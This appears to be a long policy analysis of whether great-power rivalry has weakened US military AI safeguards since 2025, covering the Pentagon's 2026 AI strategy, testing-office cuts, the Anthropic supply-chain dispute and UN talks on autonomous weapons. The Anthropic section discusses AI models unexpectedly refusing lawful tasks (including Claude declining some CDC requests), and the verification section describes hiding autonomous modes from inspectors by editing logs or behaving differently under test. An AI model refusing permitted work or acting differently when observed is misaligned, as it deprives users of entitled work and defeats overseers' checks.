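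People's stated opinions of AI were a poor predictor of how they used its advice. In the nine-country survey, 46 percent agreed that AI is more accurate than people, far more than could have disagreed. Yet when both the AI and the human analyst had been extensively tested, participants changed their answers more often for the analyst. The cadets doubted that AI was more accurate than people but followed AI and human advisers about equally often. Among cadets and young civilians together, neither opinions nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow its wrong advice. An army choosing people to review targets would therefore learn more from watching them do the task than from asking whether they trust AI.

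A similar gap appeared in the game Intelligence Rising. Teams playing American companies often resisted their government's requests to develop autonomous weapons, but in quite a few games they agreed in return for resources or favourable policies. Real AI researchers who say in surveys that they would refuse such work might also change their minds for a good enough offer, or if they thought a rival was about to deploy the same weapon.

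The two attitude surveys cannot test whether fear of a rival makes people willing to give up safety checks. They questioned the public and cadets, not AI researchers, and none of their statements about AI mentioned weapons or a foreign rival. In a simple experiment, researchers could describe the same untested weapon to officers, engineers and members of the public, tell a random half of each group that China already has one, and ask everyone how many months of testing it should undergo before soldiers use it. If the half who heard about China chose fewer months, that would be direct evidence of the effect. The cadets' example suggests also watching what the same officers do when a real test schedule slips.

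## Whether rivalry has loosened safeguards since 2025

Officials usually need a written order to drop or shorten a safety check, so if rivalry makes armed forces less careful, there should be evidence of it in official documents. The United States has issued many such orders since 2025, and it has almost certainly loosened some safeguards. But officials have given several reasons for this, and foreign competition is only one of them.

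### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the whole Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", it contains the line about "imperfect alignment" from his speech that month. It goes further than the speech by setting deadlines and giving officials new powers.

| Measure | Timing | Check it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the latest commercial models | Within 30 days of public release | Testing before personnel rely on a model |
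| "Barrier Removal Board" | Meets monthly | Pentagon rules that no law requires |
| "Any lawful use" terms in AI contracts | Within 180 days, or by 8 July 2026 | Limits that developers place on their models |
| Measures of deployment speed for seven lead projects | Monthly reports | Managers' willingness to wait for test results |

Developers cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test each new model before approving it for operations. A month may be plenty of time to test a chatbot that drafts job descriptions, but it is very little for a model that ranks targets, and the strategy's 30-day goal applies to both. The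 early access that the government negotiated with developers in June could give testers up to another month. Quick updates can improve safety, however, because newer models often make fewer mistakes.

Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". He may mean duplicate paperwork rather than the tests themselves, since he objects to policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". But the Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, and many of the Pentagon's safety rules are its own policy. These include Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, so the board could apparently waive the senior reviews that the directive requires. No public record shows that it has done so.

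The contract terms remove a different check, the developer's usage policy, which can forbid things that the law allows. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so a developer that accepts "any lawful use" leaves it to the Pentagon to limit them through the law of war and its own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

The measures of speed may have the widest effect. Hegseth orders officials to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and says future funding will depend mainly on use and mission effect. He does not order them to count errors or accidents. A manager who spent an extra month on testing would look slow in the monthly report, with no record of any accident the testing had prevented.

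Hegseth calls military AI a race several times and an "AI arms race" once. Yet in the unclassified text he never names China or Russia, and he claims that the United States is ahead. He attributes the race partly to the pace of American companies. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants the department to match the speed of the private AI sector. Some of the haste may therefore come from wanting to keep up with suppliers. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large, publicly known lead has room to be careful. A government that claims a lead and still accepts more risk either thinks the lead is fragile or has other reasons to hurry.

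### Fewer people to check the tests

The largest known cut to independent testing came before the strategy. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get assessments of new weapons from outside the services buying them. In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, remove duplicated work and get equipment to troops faster. Those reasons could apply even without a foreign rival.

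The services' own agencies still carry out most of the tests, but halving the office's staff leaves fewer people to challenge a weak test plan or tell Congress that a weapon has failed. The office also helps judge whether testers have tried autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. No public evidence links the cut to a particular faulty AI system, but such a link would take years to appear, and the office, which would have been well placed to find it, has lost half its staff.

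Congress may let a military command test some of the weapons it buys. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate committee's proposal for a robotics command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The command would know its equipment well and could test it quickly, but it would be judging weapons that its own leaders had paid for and promised to deliver. The 1983 law was meant to avoid that conflict of interest.

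Under the September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, officials now have more to justify when they refuse a request than when they approve one. Besides requiring short legal reviews and banning repeat safety reviews, the memo tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, says that anyone who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to a central task force. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Approvals can be temporary or conditional when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

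Other rules have become stricter. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 developers have had to treat code written by AI as "unverified input". A person must approve AI-generated changes to any function that affects safety or security, and the code must go through much the same review as code written by hand. The Pentagon issued this rule eight months after the strategy, so the push for speed has not removed every check. The rule may have been easier to accept because bad code wastes the Pentagon's own time and money.

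### The autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update to Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in June 2026, which was due on 3 September. The 2023 version therefore remains in force and still formally requires senior reviews.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which contains the order, does not tell Hegseth to weaken the directive. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that fielded systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable". A new version of the directive could be stricter in places, for instance by covering decision-support software that the current one leaves out.

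The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon quietly approved in April 2026 says, in a passage quoted by NDTV, that the speed of future warfare, "along with our adversaries' own advances in AI", may require "completely autonomous systems". Of the public documents, this one most directly connects a rival's progress with removing people from a decision.

It predicts what may become necessary and does not order anyone to drop a check. The same chapter warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Joint Staff, which advises the defence secretary, told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on exercises and war games, so some of the thinking may predate the current administration.

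### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to seriously resist the rule on "any lawful use". Since March 2025 the company had supplied military users with a special version of Claude on looser terms than its commercial customers got. These terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

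In the autumn of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told him that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply.

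Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

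Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict.

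On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation before her did not meet the terms of the law it was made under, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

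On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Its ruling only partly conflicts with Lin's. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the appeals judges did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that the second law, passed in 2018, does not require one. They disagreed with her about the reason for the designation, which they attributed to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

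On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided yet.

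### Will the software work in battle?

The Pentagon's argument about reliability is worth taking seriously whatever Hegseth's motives were. A commander who depends on software must know it will work under attack. If a language model helps coordinate a ship's defence against missiles, and its developer has trained it to refuse autonomous killing, it might misclassify the defence as a forbidden use and stop. The crew of the Vincennes had less than a minute for its final decision, so a refusal lasting even that long could lead to the loss of a ship.

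Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern in the majority opinion. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In 2025, Claude had declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which gave the government an example of a refusal. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask, which no officer could do with a missile approaching.

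The government's lawyers also said that a model is too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The buyer therefore has to trust the maker. If the maker openly objects to some military uses, a reasonable buyer could fear that its next model will reflect that objection, even if nobody intends any harm.

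There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a company's terms of service. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. But he argues that a company embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations".

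The evidence about Claude is weaker than these arguments. The disease-control agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin found that the two limits on the military version existed only in the contract. Once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or switch it off. The appeals majority worried more about limits the company might train into a model. Testing before deployment would catch some of these, but it could easily miss a refusal that occurs only in rare combat conditions.

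The courts also gave different accounts of an overseas operation in which the military used Claude. The appeals court described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed that use. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei then confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The opacity of the models is also a reason to limit their use. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testers who cannot rule out that a model will refuse to fire also cannot rule out that it will fire at the wrong target, which was Anthropic's reason for the limit on autonomous warfare. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, but a contract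 that permits every lawful use does not make any of them more predictable. The reliability argument is therefore a good reason to test language models for longer, or to keep them out of such jobs altogether, and it fits poorly with a 30-day deadline.

Rivalry with China explains little of this dispute. According to Lin's summary, the four-page memo in which Michael justified the designation is mainly about trust and control. Expelling a leading supplier is also a strange choice for a government that believes it is in a close race. MeriTalk reports that seventeen former national security officials urged the court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling could deprive the government of access to advanced AI while it competes with China and could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all.

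Rivalry between companies mattered more, because Hegseth had other suppliers and could threaten Anthropic at little risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

### How other developers changed their rules

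Other developers had begun to relax their rules before Hegseth took office. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its ban on military use. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against its work on Maven.

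Google's executives cited "a global competition" for leadership in AI as a reason for the change and argued that democracies should win that competition. This is better evidence that rivalry has loosened safeguards than anything in the Anthropic case, because a developer removed a specific limit and pointed to competition between countries. But a company that wants government work has a strong incentive to describe such a change as patriotic, and five months later Google signed one of the Pentagon's agreements worth up to $200 million.

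Those agreements are small compared with the companies' other income, so sales to the Pentagon alone are not a convincing explanation either. The government can keep a developer's models off the market, as it did with export controls in June 2026, so its goodwill may matter more to the developer than the contracts. Employees' attitudes may also have changed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made defence work respectable to many people who had opposed it in 2018.

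Since June the government has had less need to persuade AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary of the presidential memorandum, reports that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This second rule would address the Pentagon's fear of a sudden shutdown even if developers kept a few limits on use.

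Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can keep such limits and survive, though the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still sold shares to the public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The article quotes Michael as saying that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two limits in the court record. Either the terms forbid more than Lin's account suggests, or Michael was describing them loosely on television.

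### Caution in Chinese and Russian documents

Official Chinese statements combine urgency with caution. At the Communist Party congress in 2022, President Xi Jinping called for faster development of uncrewed and intelligent combat forces. In a paper submitted to a United Nations meeting ten months earlier, the Chinese government had urged major powers to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. A country that believes it is behind has something to gain from slowing the country ahead, so the paper is weak evidence of China's own restraint.

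Articles written for Chinese officers are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. In July 2025 PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, carried an article warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and expose the military to legal charges. The article called for research on the law and ethics of such machines. In a 2024 study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found concerns about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems.

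Chinese articles urging caution are not orders. The short deadlines that Probasco and colleagues found in the Chinese military's purchasing requests suggest more haste, though haste does less harm in prototypes. China has published nothing like Hegseth's strategy and no figures on how many people test its weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the articles make the military more cautious. The Party may also have its own reason for restraint, since machines that act without orders would weaken its control over the armed forces.

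Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022. In its statements to the United Nations, Russia accepts that people must remain responsible for such weapons but insists that each state should decide how to control them, which leaves room for almost any practice. Russia's most autonomous drones, such as the V2U, have appeared in Ukraine, where the pressure to remove the pilot comes from enemy jamming. That pressure would exist without any peacetime race.

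No public document in either country shows officials dropping a particular safety check because of American progress. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because both governments keep far more of their internal rules secret than the United States does.

### Politics and the experience of war

The timing of the American changes suggests that rivalry with China was not enough to cause them. The Pentagon already saw China as its main competitor in 2023, when it launched Replicator to offset China's advantage in numbers. Yet it kept the senior reviews when it reissued Directive 3000.09 that year. The sharper changes came after a new administration took office in January 2025. Hegseth's cut to the testing office also came more than three months before the Beijing parade that made American officials worry about Chinese drones.

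Domestic politics explains much of the difference. The administration was cutting staff and regulations across the government, including in offices that had nothing to do with China. In his strategy, Hegseth introduces the passage on responsible AI with the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", then attacks diversity policies and "social ideology". Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". The cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team also fit this explanation, because a team of ten was unlikely to slow an arms race.

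The experience of war is another cause. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Hegseth used the fighting in Ukraine to justify the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. He argued that the war showed that no single drone wins wars and that armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly. That would be good advice even for a country with no great-power rival. Attacks by Iranian drones on American troops are a similar reason to approve counter-drone weapons faster.

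Rivalry may still have made these choices easier to defend. An official who wants fewer rules for other reasons can cite China and meet less resistance. Scharre feared this when he warned governments against talk of a race. In that case, rivalry would have affected how far the cuts went, even if it did not cause them.

### The cost of delay

Supporters of the new rules can argue that people also die because of slow safety reviews, though less visibly than in accidents. Suppose a counter-drone weapon would save two lives a month at bases under attack. A three-month review would lead to six deaths, so it would be worth doing only if it prevented more than six over the weapon's service. A review that might stop the weapon from shooting down an airliner could easily prevent more than that, but a second safety review of the same weapon for the same use probably would not.

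Delay may also weaken deterrence. An enemy that expects American forces to spend years approving new equipment has a reason to attack before it arrives, as Greek leaders considered doing before the Ottoman dreadnoughts were due. This argument is strongest for defences, which save lives and pose little threat to the other side. It is also strong for cheap systems that soldiers can stop using if they fail.

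It is weaker for software that chooses targets located among civilians. The people who bear the risk of a mistake are mostly foreigners, whom American officials may not weigh as heavily as their own troops. A serious failure can also weaken deterrence if it drives away allies or makes commanders distrust their equipment. Some of the checks that the Pentagon has cut took little time. At Minab, an analyst who compared an old label with a recent satellite image would have delayed the strike by minutes.

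### How to tell whether rivalry was the cause

The most direct evidence that rivalry has loosened safeguards would come from internal records. If the Barrier Removal Board's minutes showed that officials waived a test because a Chinese system was close to entering service, that would be far stronger evidence than general talk of a race. Minutes showing that they waived tests because of cost or political priorities would count against the claim. The board meets every month, so it should already have enough minutes to study, but the Pentagon has not published them.

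Comparing programmes would also help show whether rivalry is the main cause. If it were, the Pentagon should have cut more checks on drones that fly beside fighters, which have a close Chinese counterpart, than on payroll software, where a rival's lead would not raise fears of losing a war. The January strategy instead applies the same 30-day target and contract terms everywhere, which looks more like a general preference for speed.

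The overdue update to Directive 3000.09 may provide an earlier test. If Hegseth removes the senior review only for weapons that match a known Chinese programme and explains the threat, rivalry will be a plausible cause. If he removes it for every autonomous weapon, his dislike of regulation will be the simpler explanation. A later administration with different politics could provide stronger evidence. Rivalry would look much less important if that administration restored the testing office while China kept advancing, and more important if it left the cuts in place.

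## Agreements to limit military AI

A government can rewrite its safety rules at any time, as the Pentagon has done since 2025. An international agreement is harder to drop, and it can assure each government that its rivals have accepted the same limits. States have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss limits on autonomous weapons. They have agreed on a description of these weapons and on some general principles, but not on a treaty. There is no public evidence that the talks have led any armed force to give up a weapon.

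### How one state can block a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. The convention contains mostly general rules. Separate protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Each member chooses which protocols to join.

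Members adopt a new protocol by consensus, so a single state can block it. A state may want to block a protocol even though it is free not to join, because a ban can make a weapon harder to export or to station in an ally's territory even if the owner never signs. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. The rule's advantage is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks.

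The need for consensus also weakens the texts that do pass. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on the "elements" of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from December, described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A drone that homes in on a tank its pilot has picked would fall outside that description.

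The final report affirms that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or their predictability, reliability and traceability. Testers could have measured at least some of those qualities. "Human judgment" is much vaguer, and the Pentagon's directive already requires it, so the United States could accept the text without changing any of its weapons.

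### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty hoped that the November 2026 conference would open formal negotiations. On the first day, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because of the dispute, and the conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

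Delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. Some objected to "negotiate", so they settled on a milder verb, which English-language reports give as "elaborate" or "develop". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open".

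This is a small advance, because the group's previous task was only to list elements. But states that oppose a treaty gave up very little, since they can still block one in 2028.

### The case for a treaty

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed negotiations before the conference, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

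The main legal argument for limiting autonomous weapons is that commanders must judge before an attack whether it would cause excessive harm to civilians, which requires them to predict what the weapon will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit, or when and where. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users cannot predict, and to restrict others, such as drones that hunt only tanks.

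Treaty supporters also fear that these weapons will spread quickly because they are cheap. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate warned at a preparatory meeting in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The delegate added that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements.

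### The case against one

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to control its own. He also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm attacks cause. That is possible, since a drone that can still recognise a tank after jamming cuts its link may endanger fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. But this applies only to reliable weapons, and Russia had helped remove the word "reliability" from the experts' report.

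The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. In October it proposed a five-year process leading to non-binding guidelines, whereas the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year. The best US argument is that the technology is changing fast, so a definition written now could ban a useful defence against missiles and still miss the next generation of attack drones. India's delegate said that countries face different threats and that rules should not stigmatise a technology or hold back legitimate research.

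Singapore supports binding rules in principle, but its delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries with the most capable weapons stayed out. The history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, partly supports this. Supporters of a ban gave up on the convention and agreed their own treaty in 2008, which the United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. But the treaty did lead its members to destroy the stockpiles they had declared.

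Some countries' positions are unclear. An analyst quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* calls China's position deliberately ambiguous, because it favours a binding agreement only when conditions are "mature". Reports about France and Germany conflict. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries demanding a timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, lists them among the opponents. The confusion may stem from France's statement in September, in which its delegate said the new mandate could be for negotiations but offered to accept less if others disagreed.

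### What the October vote shows

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5 for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

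Support for a treaty is also weaker than the vote suggests. By September, only 76 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 70 were members of the convention, or 55 percent of its membership. It is much easier for a government to vote for a resolution than to accept limits on its own weapons.

The total has barely changed since 2023, when the committee's first vote on the subject was 164 to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That resolution mainly asked for a report, so support has held steady even though the request has become more demanding. The United States neither opposed the 2023 text nor abstained. Its later objection could reflect the stronger text, the change of administration or both, and the votes alone can't show which mattered more.

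### Voluntary declarations

Governments that don't want a treaty can sign a declaration instead. The main declarations come from a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed text. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did.

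The principles include human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and thorough testing. A competent armed force would want most of these anyway, so refusing to sign doesn't prove that a country is careless. The Dutch defence minister told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. His remark is evidence that rivalry discourages governments from making promises, but not that it makes their weapons less safe.

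### The United States and China

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) describes this as the first step of its kind between the two countries. The statement probably changed little in practice, because the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022 and there was no public sign that China planned to let a machine launch its missiles.

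The United States has been less willing to accept broader wording. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a resolution demanding human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution. The systems it covers include the sensors and software that warn of an attack. A president who ordered a nuclear strike because of a false warning from an AI system would still satisfy the 2024 statement, because a human would have made the decision.

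Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. If a drone attacked a ship by mistake, the country that owned it could use such a channel to say so before the other side retaliated. But Trump ruled out slowing down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

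The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These commitments differ, since a ship's automatic defence against missiles would break the first but perhaps not the second. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a vaguer account in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

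### Why software is hard to inspect

Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy 2,692 missiles. Missiles are large enough for inspectors to count, and replacements take months to build in factories that inspectors can also watch. By contrast, a software update may be enough to give a weapon an autonomous mode. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, looks the same whether or not an operator has to approve each attack.

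Outsiders disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. Experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in combat, while campaigners say that some armed forces have already deployed them. Months of combat footage have not resolved this disagreement, so a short visit by an inspector is unlikely to resolve it.

Inspectors would have several things to check, but each check would reveal something useful to a rival.

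| What inspectors could check | What it might show | How a state could get round it | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Whether a state can train very large models | Use small commercial chips, which are enough for a drone | Size of the stock and who supplies it |
| Data centres | Rough scale of training, from electricity use | Train in a commercial centre among civilian customers | Location and capacity, which would help in planning an attack |
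| Test records | Whether testers tried the weapon without an operator | Keep a second set of records | Conditions in which the weapon fails |
| Weapon logs | Whether a person approved each attack | Edit the logs or load software that does not write them | Tactics, reaction times and operators' positions |
| Exercises | What a weapon does when it loses its link | Switch the autonomous mode off for the day | Range, speed and numbers |

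Checks on chips and data centres would work much better for an agreement on frontier models than for one on drones. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, whereas The Fourth Law sells a drone guidance module in Ukraine for about $300. Enforcing a ban on autonomous drones by counting chips would mean tracking parts found in ordinary cameras and phones.

Logs look more promising, and cryptography could limit what they reveal. A state could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could pick drones at random and compare fingerprints without reading the program. A match would show that the software hasn't changed, but not that it waits for a person's approval. Someone would still have to examine the original version, and the owner could load a different one after the inspection.

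Ukrainian engineers often retrain their target-recognition software, so inspectors would also need a rule for deciding which updates count. The experts' report of September 2026 doesn't contain one. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems as unfinished work.

During exercises, inspectors could jam the weapon's link to its operator and watch whether it broke off its attack or chose a target itself. The owner could cheat, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The number of people involved would be harder to disguise. A strike by a piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, so a unit that launched 500 drones at once would need 1,500 to 3,000. If it used only 100 people, inspectors would have good reason to ask whether the drones were choosing their own targets. They would not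 have proof, because better software also lets one person direct several drones.

### A ban that held and a ban that failed

The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, is one of the more successful weapons bans. China had already marketed such a weapon by then, and the United States had been developing one. The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers with a purpose-built laser since it was adopted.

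The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the most thorough inspections of any arms treaty, but Syria broke it. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 of its production facilities but later concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy its whole arsenal, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, and Syrian forces used chemical weapons again.

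The usefulness of the weapon seems to explain more of this difference than the quality of the inspections. An army that gave up blinding lasers lost little, because it could still shoot the same soldiers, and the protocol allowed lasers for range-finding and disabling sensors. Syria's government was fighting for survival against rebels and civilians who had little protection from gas and could not retaliate with it. Its ally Russia could also veto punishment in the UN Security Council. Inspections removed much of Syria's arsenal and exposed the gaps in its declaration, but they could not make anyone act on the findings.

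Two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that a ban lasts when its members lose little by obeying it and expect to suffer for breaking it. An agreement to keep nuclear launches under human control would meet the first condition, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. A ban on drones that attack people without a pilot would be much harder to keep. Soldiers are constant targets in Ukraine, and jamming of the link between pilot and drone gives both armies a reason to do without the pilot.

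### Do limits favour cheats?

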